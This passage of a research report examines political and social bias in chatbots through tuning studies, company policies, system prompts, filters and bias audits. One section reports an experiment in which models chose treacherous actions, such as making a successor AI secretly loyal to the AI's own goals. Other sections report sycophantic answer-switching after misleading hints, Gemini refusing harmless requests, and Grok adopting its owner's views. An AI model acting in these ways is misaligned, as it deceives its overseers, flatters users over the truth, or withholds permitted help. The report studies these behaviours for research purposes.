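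The studies also used different training data. Yahia and colleagues studied ordinary tuning, while Liu and colleagues trained models directly on the opinions they later measured. A fair comparison needs both kinds of test on the same models, and Liu and colleagues ran both. Their tuned models scored 2 to 4 points lower on CrowS-Pairs than the base models, but the score hardly varied with the mixture of opinions. Results on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, were also fairly stable across mixtures.

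A third test, DiscrimEval, gave a less reassuring result. In this test, the model makes yes-or-no decisions about people who differ in age, gender and race. The influence of these traits changed with the mixture of opinions, most clearly when opinions were mixed by party and when nearly all the examples came from one group. Their influence rose in some cases and fell in others, so a developer who adjusts a model's politics could alter its decisions about people in unpredictable ways.

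### Pretraining text that outlasts tuning

The early appearance of stereotypes suggests that pretraining has effects that tuning does not remove, but following one model through its training cannot separate the effect of the text from other influences. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing the pretraining text and keeping the tuning the same. They studied how AI systems behave, not social bias, and asked whether a model that reads about treacherous AI systems becomes more likely to act treacherously.

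The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The first learned from ordinary web text, and the second from the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added artificial documents, amounting to about 1 per cent of the text, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own.

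Before tuning, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time. The figure was 31 per cent for the filtered model, 51 per cent for the one with extra stories of bad behaviour and 9 per cent for the one with stories of good behaviour. On scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, the last model chose the bad action 6 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

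All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained with the good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. Because the tuning was the same, the difference must come from the earlier text or from chance variation between training runs. The researchers trained each model only once, but a 25-point gap would be large for chance variation.

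After tuning, however, the model that had read extra stories of bad behaviour chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to target with tuning once a model has seen plenty of it. A bias in the pretraining text can persist, shrink or reverse after tuning.

The tuning was also poorly suited to countering the effects of pretraining. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, not with AI systems pursuing their own goals, and it included no reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined a similar technique, which adds such documents late in pretraining, and found that models relied much less on the motives in those documents when reinforcement learning replaced SFT. Pretraining text probably matters most on subjects that the later examples don't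 cover, which could include many social biases that no developer has thought to address.

### Biases that tuning adds

Tuning can also produce a bias that the base model hardly shows. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer after a misleading hint. In one version, the user says, "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". In others, the prompt includes wrongly solved examples or a false earlier reply from the model.

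The researchers compared five base models with their tuned versions on the same prompts. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from the right answer to the suggested wrong one 11 times, and the tuned version about 5,950 times. In three other families, the base model switched 1 to 4 per cent as often as the tuned one. Only Qwen2.5 switched less after tuning, from 5,580 times to about 3,680. Its developers had used earlier tuned models to filter and write some of its pretraining text, which may have passed on the tendency to switch.

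These counts could exaggerate the effect of tuning. Liu and colleagues' base models picked the same letter whatever the question, and a model that does this cannot follow a hint. But Gupta and colleagues also examined activations, and in the four model families that fit the pattern, the base models' activations contained only a weak trace of the hints. Tuning therefore seems to have created most of the tendency to follow hints. On political questions, a model that defers to its user may give a conservative and a liberal different answers.

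### What a developer can rely on

SFT is the most dependable of the three methods for changing what a model says on a subject, provided the examples cover that subject and are balanced. Developers usually use it first, then add DPO or reinforcement learning. If the SFT examples lean to one side, the later stages may preserve or amplify that bias, and balanced preference pairs may not be enough to correct it.

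No form of tuning in these studies reliably removed the associations a model had learned in pretraining. A developer who has balanced a chatbot's answers on abortion still has to test it for social bias.

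## How do developers decide what a model may say, and how do they enforce it?

A developer has to decide what counts as a balanced answer on a subject such as abortion before it can make a chatbot give one. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their models should behave, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes system prompts for its chatbot, Grok. Google's practice is easiest to see in the questions its chatbot, Gemini, declines to answer. Companies enforce their policies by training models on them, writing them into system prompts or building filters, but the models' answers do not always follow the policies.

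### What the policies ask for

The companies all want their models to answer factual questions truthfully, but they differ on which sources to trust. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to use reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Anthropic asks for accurate and comprehensive answers on politically sensitive topics in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. xAI started from distrust, telling Grok to be "extremely skeptical" in the first prompts it published, in May 2025, according to *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. By July it was also telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Two models told to be truthful could therefore give different accounts of how a riot began if one is told to rely on established newspapers and the other to distrust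 them.

Evidence alone cannot settle a value question such as whether euthanasia should be legal. OpenAI wants its models to describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives on such questions without taking a stance, except on fundamental human rights violations. For example, a model asked whether slavery should be legal should clearly state that slavery is wrong. Anthropic wants Claude to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

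Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the system prompt it introduced for that model on 9 November 2026, allows Claude to withhold an opinion even when a user asks for one, and to decline to give a one-word answer on a contested issue. OpenAI gives a more playful example, in which the model responds to a user who insists on an answer by tossing an imaginary coin and saying "yes".

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most clearly on one-sided text. OpenAI's models should generally write it on request, such as an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys or for Stalin as a good leader. In OpenAI's examples, the model mentions the millions of deaths before arguing for Stalin, but adds no caveat to the argument about buildings. Claude should also write the best case for almost any position, except very extreme ones such as those that endanger children. But it should present this as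 the case that defenders would make, and end with opposing arguments or disputed evidence, whichever side the user chose. This protects readers who might otherwise see only one side, but is a nuisance for a student who needs a debating speech.

xAI's prompt of 13 July 2025 was more restrictive in one respect. If a user tried to force a partisan answer to a subjective political question, Grok could ignore the demand and give a non-partisan one.

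OpenAI and Anthropic both let deployers change these defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user who asks whether it believes in affirmative action gets a plain "no". OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI generally allows such instructions in other companies' products but not where people expect objectivity, particularly in ChatGPT.

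OpenAI treats social bias more strictly than political slant. In one of its examples, a model scores the same mathematical proof for two students, Mike and Maria, and giving Maria a lower mark breaks a rule that no deployer or user can override. Objectivity on politics is only a default. A default makes sense for a company that sells to campaign groups as well as schools, but it means that users cannot tell from OpenAI's policy alone how balanced a particular product will be.

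Gemini has been the most cautious chatbot on politics. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025 and asked again up to five times if a chatbot would not choose an answer. Only Gemini consistently refused, explaining that as an AI it had no political beliefs. *LLM Civic Discourse*, an overview of research on chatbots and politics, cites reporting that Gemini is far more reluctant than other models to discuss political figures and elections.

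Gemini's reticence may come from Google's app rather than from the model's weights. The Oversight Board bypassed the app when it asked Gemini 3 Flash for flyers and limericks, and the model refused none of the requests. But the two tests used different versions of Gemini and different tasks, so they do not show whether the app is the cause.

Publishing a policy also does not settle who may change it. The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not say who is in charge of changes to the constitution or who has to approve them. OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. According to its *Model Release Notes*, some changes in September 2025 drew on public input, the December 2025 revision mostly concerned teenagers, and the August 2026 revision also clarified how a model should handle false premises.

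### Training on the policy

Training builds a policy into the model's weights, so the policy remains in place when other companies use the model in their products. Anthropic uses Claude's constitution to produce training examples and rank answers, according to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026). *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) also describes "character training", a form of reinforcement learning that rewards answers for matching a list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

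Models follow their training only approximately. *SpecEval* (2025) turned the published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts and used language models to judge the answers of 16 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79 per cent on average but did worse on the rule against political manipulation. OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions. Some apparent failures may be mistakes by the judges, which had to interpret the same loosely worded rules. OpenAI does not promise full compliance. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour and partly a target to train towards.

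Training a model to change one behaviour can also change others unintentionally. In June 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its o4-mini model meant to improve the length of answers. Within a week, automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content, and the company went back to the earlier version. Returning to a saved model is quicker than teaching a model a new rule, because a new rule requires the developer to prepare examples, train and test again.

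Outsiders can read the policy, but they rarely see the examples and rewards used to enforce it, and they cannot tell which older rules a model still follows. The traits Anthropic listed in 2025 included a refusal to generate rhetoric that people could use for political advertisements or propaganda, but the November 2026 prompt tells Claude to write persuasive political content on request. If Claude's training still includes that trait, the training and the prompt conflict, and a user cannot predict which will prevail.

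### How far a system prompt can move a model

A developer can change a system prompt without changing the model's weights. According to the programmer Lucas Hansen, quoted in Fortune (2025), such an edit can change a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. OpenAI edited a system prompt in January 2026 to make one of its models more conversational. Anthropic published new versions of the Claude Opus 5 system prompt on 30 October and 9 November 2026.

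To measure how much a prompt can change, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, tested seven commercial models in May 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. The models had to agree or disagree with 70 political statements on a five-step scale. Each model did this ten times with an ordinary prompt and ten times with each of 12 personas, which were descriptions of 70 to 250 words in phrases such as "You believe". The personas were economically left-wing or right-wing, or socially libertarian or authoritarian, and each came in three strengths. The researchers collected 63,700 answers and calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from the prompt:

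share = Σ (average score with that prompt − overall average)² / Σ (score − overall average)²

The prompt accounted for 88 per cent of the variation across all the scores on the economic scale and 93 per cent on the social scale. The choice of model accounted for 2.5 and 0.7 per cent, respectively.

These percentages depend heavily on how extreme the personas are. Suppose model A scores 20 with a left-wing prompt and 80 with a right-wing one, and model B scores 30 and 90. The overall average is 55, and the squared distances from it add up to 3,700. The averages for the two prompts are 25 and 85, each 30 points from the overall average, so the prompts account for 4 × 30² = 3,600, or 97 per cent of the total. The models account for the other 3 per cent. With milder prompts, A might score 48 and 52, and B 58 and 62. The models are still 10 points apart, but now they account for 86 per cent of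 the variation and the prompts for 14 per cent.

Bućan and colleagues accept that the prompt's large share of the variation is partly a result of their study design, but they deny that the model's small share is too. The example shows, however, that stronger prompts shrink the model's share even if the models differ as much as before. The researchers are right that a model that resisted the personas would have stood out, and none did. They also cite an earlier audit of 26 models that kept the persona the same and varied the wording of the questionnaire. The choice of model explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in that audit.

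With the most authoritarian persona, the average score on a scale from authority (0) to liberty (100) fell from about 56 to 6. The models chose the neutral answer 38 per cent of the time with the ordinary prompt but 2 per cent with the most extreme left-wing persona. However, five of the seven models gave less left-wing answers on economics with that persona than with the next strongest, so stronger wording did not always have a stronger effect.

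The most extreme right-wing persona moved the models 52 points, compared with 38 for its left-wing counterpart. Six of the seven models started on the left of both scales, so they had further to move towards the right-wing extreme, and they still ended up slightly further from it than from the left-wing one. The larger shift therefore does not mean that the models adopted conservative personas more readily.

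The test probably exaggerates what a prompt can do in ordinary use. The models had to choose one of five labels, so they could not give a qualified answer, and a model that plays a character on request might still write a news summary the same way as before. Most chatbot users also cannot edit the system prompt, but deployers can, so a company could build a partisan chatbot on almost any of these models with a page of text.

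Only some of these prompts are public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic publishes current and past prompts for Claude's website and phone apps, but not for its coding tool, Claude Code, or its office assistant, Cowork. The published prompts do not apply to the programming interface through which other companies use Claude, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*.

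OpenAI tells its models to keep prompts private by default and to avoid confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist. It compares a prompt to a training manual for customer service staff and points out that a rule against revealing dangerous information may itself contain that information. That risk is a good reason to hide instructions about weapons, but a weaker reason to hide instructions about elections.

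A prompt can also fail because the model does not follow it. Anthropic found that its prompt can make a substantial difference to even-handedness but calls it "not a foolproof method". xAI repeatedly tried to move Grok's answers to the right in 2025, but they changed unevenly. The Decoder reports that The New York Times tested successive versions and found that by 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

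Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to further tuning rather than to prompt edits, but the two explanations are compatible. Changes within a few days of a prompt edit probably come from the edit, but Brookings tested Grok later in the year, when xAI had also had time to retrain it.

### Filters

A filter works outside the model, so a developer can tighten or remove it without retraining the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has one that checks for risky subjects, such as cybersecurity, and sends some requests to Claude Opus 5 instead. Anthropic says that it set the filter conservatively, and that the filter sometimes catches harmless requests but triggers in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Anthropic also uses classifiers that attach reminders for the model to read, for example about ethics or copyright. The model still decides how to answer after reading a reminder, so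 reminders have less predictable results than blocks.

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate filter can stop more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that 1,000 of a million sessions are dangerous, and a filter catches 950 of them but also stops 4 per cent of the rest. It then stops 39,960 harmless sessions, which are about 98 per cent of all the sessions it stops. A company may accept this to prevent a cyberattack. It is harder to justify when a filter looks for words such as "election" and stops people who want to know where to vote.

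The errors may also affect some kinds of speech more than others. *LLM Civic Discourse* cites research that found that speech related to identity is more likely than other speech to be wrongly suppressed. Similarly, word lists for cleaning a corpus remove harmless text about transgender people. Users can rarely see a filter's rules or tell whether it caused a refusal. *LLM Civic Discourse* also mentions long-term monitoring that showed companies making unannounced changes to how they moderate politically important topics.

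### Choosing the sources

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a developer can also influence answers by choosing which sources they search. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, runs on technology from the search company Perplexity. In the Brookings test, it cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but its answers placed it on the left in both quizzes. Many of the articles had little to do with the question. For a question about public broadcasting, for example, it cited an article about the Chinese Communist Party. The model probably relied on its training instead.

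This method is easier to inspect than training because readers can see which sources a chatbot cites, though not which articles the search left out. A page of conservative links may also mislead readers about how conservative the answer is.

Searching can also bring in views that the developer did not choose. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering a political question. The Decoder gives an example in which Grok searched for Musk's views while reasoning about immigration policy. Its system prompt contained no instruction to consult them, and for contentious topics it called for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders".

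xAI explained that when someone asked Grok what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what its maker or Musk had said, as Willison records. Something similar happened when people asked for its surname. Grok had none, searched the web, and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI fixed both problems by editing the prompt. It told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. According to Willison (2025), it also told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. These repairs were fast, but each covered only a failure that users had already found.

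### Small edits with wide effects

In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of Nazis, America's founders and US senators from the 1800s with historically inaccurate races and sexes. Google paused the generation of images of people. It said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests that clearly should not show a range. It also said the model had become more cautious than intended and had refused some harmless requests.

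Google reasonably wanted to avoid stereotypes, as it had done with its search results for "CEO". An adjustment to search results can be limited to a particular search, but tuning an image model can affect any request for a picture of a person. The developer therefore has to anticipate exceptions, such as German soldiers in the Second World War, and test for them.

Grok's failures came mostly from its system prompt. In February 2025, users found that someone had altered its answers about who spreads misinformation so that it would not name Musk, according to PolitiFact. In May, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, Grok briefly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in what seemed like every reply, including one about a video of a cat drinking water. xAI said someone had modified the prompt in violation of its internal policies, and it began publishing Grok's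 prompts. The model receives its system prompt before every conversation, so an instruction about one subject can affect answers about any other.

The July edits to Grok's prompt were official. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. By 6 July, the prompt included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were substantiated. Within days, Grok was producing antisemitic posts, and xAI removed the instruction. The instruction did not mention Jews, but in the training text, people who boast of being politically incorrect may often go on to insult minorities. A model that has learned this association could follow the instruction by imitating them, even though it also required evidence.

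xAI's own explanation blamed the prompt, quoting a line that told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison found that this line did not appear in the history of prompts that xAI had published. Either the published record was incomplete or the line had come from somewhere else in the system. In both cases, a reader who relied on the public prompts would have missed the instruction that the company considered responsible.

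The sudden change in the US government's America.gov chatbot in 2026 may be a similar case, but no company or agency has published an explanation like xAI's.

### Can a developer approximate neutrality?

Full political neutrality is impossible, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025). An answer that looks neutral to one person looks biased to another, and a position halfway between left and right is still political. Judging neutrality by a developer's intentions or by the effect on users does not solve the problem because both are hard to measure. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people choose the data and decide how the system should respond, and each choice can introduce bias.

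The researchers quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who observed that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight techniques for approximating it in single answers, in whole systems and across the range of systems that people use. The techniques include refusing political questions, presenting all reasonable viewpoints and labelling a biased answer as biased.

One difficulty with this argument is that if there is no neutral point, it is unclear what these techniques bring a model closer to. A developer can partly avoid this problem by comparing answers with each other instead of with a neutral point. For example, in its November 2026 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to treat every party and politician with the same willingness, effort and tone, and to let answers differ only where the facts do. Someone can test whether Claude follows this rule by swapping the names of the parties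 in a request. But a person still has to decide which requests are equivalent. A request for an essay supporting higher taxes is clearly equivalent to a request for one supporting lower taxes, but a request for an essay saying vaccines work is not equivalent to a request for one saying they don't, at least for a developer that also wants accuracy.

Critics object that such techniques hide political choices behind a technical procedure, and *LLM Civic Discourse* mentions researchers who consider neutrality an ill-posed and potentially harmful goal. OpenAI, for example, has a rule to present all reasonable viewpoints, and it decided that slavery needs no second side but euthanasia does. Few people would disagree today, but a model following the same rule in 1800 might have presented slavery as an open question. Refusing to answer, one of the Stanford techniques, is also a choice. In its Model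 Spec, OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarising topic "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo.

The objection gives developers good reason to publish their choices, but not to stop trying to be even-handed. A chatbot that argues equally well for both sides on taxes is fairer than one that argues for only one side, even if nobody can define perfect neutrality. If the developer also states its exceptions, critics can dispute each of them. Anthropic takes a step towards this openness by admitting that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral" and saying that it aims for judgements a wide range of people can accept.

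Another option is to let people choose among chatbots with different political leanings, as they do with newspapers, instead of trying to make each chatbot balanced. Gab AI already offers a deliberately conservative chatbot called Arya. It gave conservative answers to almost every question in the Brookings test, though its answers to 42.5 per cent of the questions changed when the researchers repeated them. Brookings opposes partisan chatbots because it expects them to deepen polarisation. Users also need to know a chatbot's leaning to make an informed choice, and a deployer can set that leaning without telling them.

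## Do leading chatbots lean politically, and how much depends on the test?

Most leading chatbots lean somewhat to the left of the American centre when researchers ask them about contested political issues. The size of the lean varies widely between tests, and in some settings it disappears or reverses. In a newspaper's June 2026 test, 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. When a critic removed the newspaper's instructions and dropped some of its questions, the figure was about 16 per cent.

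A leftward lean also has to be measured against something, such as American voters, Swiss members of parliament, or the model's own answer to the opposite request. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that political scientists avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a deviation from neutrality, which nobody has defined well.

### Questionnaires with fixed answers

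A common method is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three such questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was the Political Compass Test, which asks whether the respondent agrees or disagrees with 62 statements. On a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right), the models scored between −1.23 and −0.42. A habit of agreeing with everything cannot explain these left-leaning scores, because 36 of the statements are right-wing and only 20 are left-wing, so someone who mildly agreed with all 62 would score about 0.26.

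The researchers also used 1,540 questions from Pew surveys and measured whether each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. For a question with K options in order, the distance is

distance = Σ |F(k) − G(k)| / (K − 1)

where F(k) is the share of the model's answers at option k or earlier, G(k) is the same share for a party's supporters, and the sum runs over every option but the last. Suppose a question offers stricter gun laws, the same laws or looser ones. In an invented survey, Democrats split 80, 15 and 5 per cent, and Republicans 20, 50 and 30. A model that always picks "stricter" is 0.125 from the Democrats and 0.55 from the Republicans. A model that always picks "the same" is 0.425 from the Democrats and 0.25 from the Republicans, so it counts as closer to the Republicans although it chose the middle option. The measure shows which party a model resembles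 more, and says little about how extreme the model is.

Each of the six models was closer to the Democrats on 57 to 63 per cent of the questions, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) tested models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German website that matches voters with parties, and also found a lean towards left-wing parties, which was stronger in larger models.

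Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, objects that such tests have their own calibration biases, and that forcing a model to choose from fixed answers is unlike ordinary use. The answers also may not predict what a model would say about a concrete decision. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year.

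Barmettler gave 66 models 67 questions from Smartvote, a questionnaire that Swiss candidates also answer, and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament. All the models fell in a narrow band on the centre-left. Eight leading models then voted yes or no on 48 real referendums, based on a summary from the official booklet. They agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

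Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has drawbacks, which moves them away from left-wing parties because those parties more often want change. This fits Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large well, since they voted no on 45 and 40 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. The other six models voted yes roughly half the time, so caution explains less of their shift.

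The models may have voted like centrists partly because they had memorized the results. GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 referendums, and press coverage of most of them was probably in its training data. Barmettler argues that memorizing results would not determine which party a model agrees with. But if centrist parties are on the winning side more often than left-wing ones, a model that had memorized the results would look centrist. The models did not do significantly worse on referendums held after their release, though there were few of those. The study is good evidence that a questionnaire score does not transfer to other political tasks, but weaker evidence that the models have an underlying centrist lean.

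### Who does the model think is asking?

Models tend to adapt their answers to the user, so part of a questionnaire score may depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this on the 500 Pew questions with the widest gaps between the parties, putting one sentence before each question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

When the user gave no introduction, the models were closer to the Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of these questions. The figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 per cent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Measured by the distance above, the average shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six models moved from left of centre to right of centre.

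The researchers think the models assume that anyone who sends a survey question without an introduction is a left-leaning academic. In a follow-up with 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. When users didn't introduce themselves, the models named the Democratic answer 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a declared progressive and 19 per cent for a declared conservative. When asked to describe the likely user, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic.

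This is suggestive, but a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, and a model that treats the Democratic answer as correct might also predict that the user wants it. Models that initially leaned further left also shifted further right for the conservative, which Törnberg and Schimmel treat as a sign of adaptation. That correlation comes from only six models, and some of it is automatic because the shift is calculated using the starting score.

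In another check, they introduced the user as a student doing homework, an ordinary American or a retiree who had received a survey in the post. The student introduction made almost no difference, and the other two moved answers to the right by 0.035 and 0.032, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. If the models leaned left mainly to please an imagined auditor, such as a professor, replacing that auditor with a retiree should have had a larger effect. The results suggest that the models do lean left by default but readily drop the lean for a user who declares other politics.

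### What Americans see in the answers

Andrew Hall and Justin Grimmer of Stanford and Sean Westwood of Dartmouth asked Americans to judge the slant of chatbots' answers. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed participants pairs of answers without naming the models. The study collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

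*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw this slant, though Democrats saw it less strongly. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived left-wing slant, four times that of Google's. Models from xAI, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI, had the second largest. Average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

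One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning.

When the researchers also instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant and rated the answers as better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance" and "complex". Google's model, for instance, gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty and concluded that there was no widespread consensus.

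Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that in a later round of the study, Grok was the most left-slanted of the major models available by late summer 2025, and only Gemini had no noticeable lean. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave the highest quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted.

People's ratings capture differences in emphasis that a questionnaire would miss, but they measure perception, and an accurate answer may look partisan to someone who rejects the facts. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing questions that depend largely on values, so their results are less informative about factual questions. OpenAI responded by describing its efforts to be neutral. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, the researchers replied that they were studying how users perceive the models, not the companies' motives.

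### The Washington Post test and its critic

In June 2026, The Washington Post asked six chatbots political questions and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 per cent and Grok 4.3 in 40 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 7 per cent and presented both sides in the rest.

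Even Gab's Arya, which gave conservative answers in the Brookings quizzes, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time and favored the left twelve times as often as the right. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, but the contrast suggests that a persona that works on a multiple-choice quiz can fail when the model has to write its own arguments.

The newspaper's instructions limited answers to 30 words and required language suitable for a 14-year-old. A critic thought that this left no room for a second side, and repeated the test, removing the restrictions one after another. The table gives the percentage of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

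| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's result | 80 | 43.3 |
| Repeat with the same instructions | similar | 38.0 |
| Without the word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8 | 0 |

The "fringe" questions included whether the US should use its military to conquer territory for resources. The critic kept a question only if at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The filter is reasonable because a model that argues only against wars of conquest agrees with most Republicans and most Democrats. The filter also lowers the figure by changing the questions, whereas the earlier steps changed only the form of the answer.

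Even the newspaper's minor instructions may have affected the responses. One told the models not to give "the essay" a title, and the critic suspects that the word "essay" encouraged them to argue for one side. However, the differences between wordings were within the margin of error.

An answer can present both sides and still favour one, so the critic had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 score the answers again by stricter standards. With the fringe questions removed, 72.6 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left at least somewhat, and 21.1 per cent did not seriously consider right-leaning arguments. Its answers were left of centre overall in 67.4 per cent of cases, but solidly left-wing in only 10.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the left in 29.5 per cent of its answers and was even-handed overall in 81.1 per cent.

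The critic wanted to show that the newspaper had exaggerated, and chose which restrictions to remove. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged models from the same companies, though the critic checked samples of the scores by hand. The last set of figures comes from only 95 answers per model, some of them repeated answers to the same question. Still, the two sets of results are compatible. A GPT-5.5 user with no word limit would usually see arguments from both sides, followed by a conclusion that tilts moderately to the left. The newspaper's measure could also make a model look more balanced than it is, since Gemini's 93 per cent shows only that it mentioned both sides, not that it treated them equally.

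### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models on longer, open-ended answers, which another model scores. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. The charged versions include a question about why the US funds "racist border militarization" and another that describes the country as "being invaded".

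The grader, GPT-5 thinking, looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. It gives an overall score from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones.

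In OpenAI's test, charged liberal questions distorted the answers more than charged conservative ones did. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models moved much further for a conservative, but both findings can be true because OpenAI measures the distance from a balanced answer. If a model starts slightly to the left, a liberal user pushes it further from balance, while a conservative user first has to cancel out the lean.

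OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of responses showed signs of political bias. Because that figure covers all responses, including those on non-political topics, the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were about politics, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 10 per cent of the political ones. The evaluation also leaves out answers that rely on web search, and its standard of objectivity comes from OpenAI's own Model Spec.

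Anthropic tests for political bias by comparing a model's answers to opposite requests, such as essays for the Democratic and the Republican position on healthcare. Its November 2025 test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic scored counterarguments separately, and Claude Opus 4.1 included them most often, in 46 per cent of its answers.

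Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 per cent of a sample of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models disagreed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted an answer that sounded helpful but avoided the request. Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are right. Hall argues that companies should not grade themselves, and found that models' ratings of slant often differed from those of ordinary Americans.

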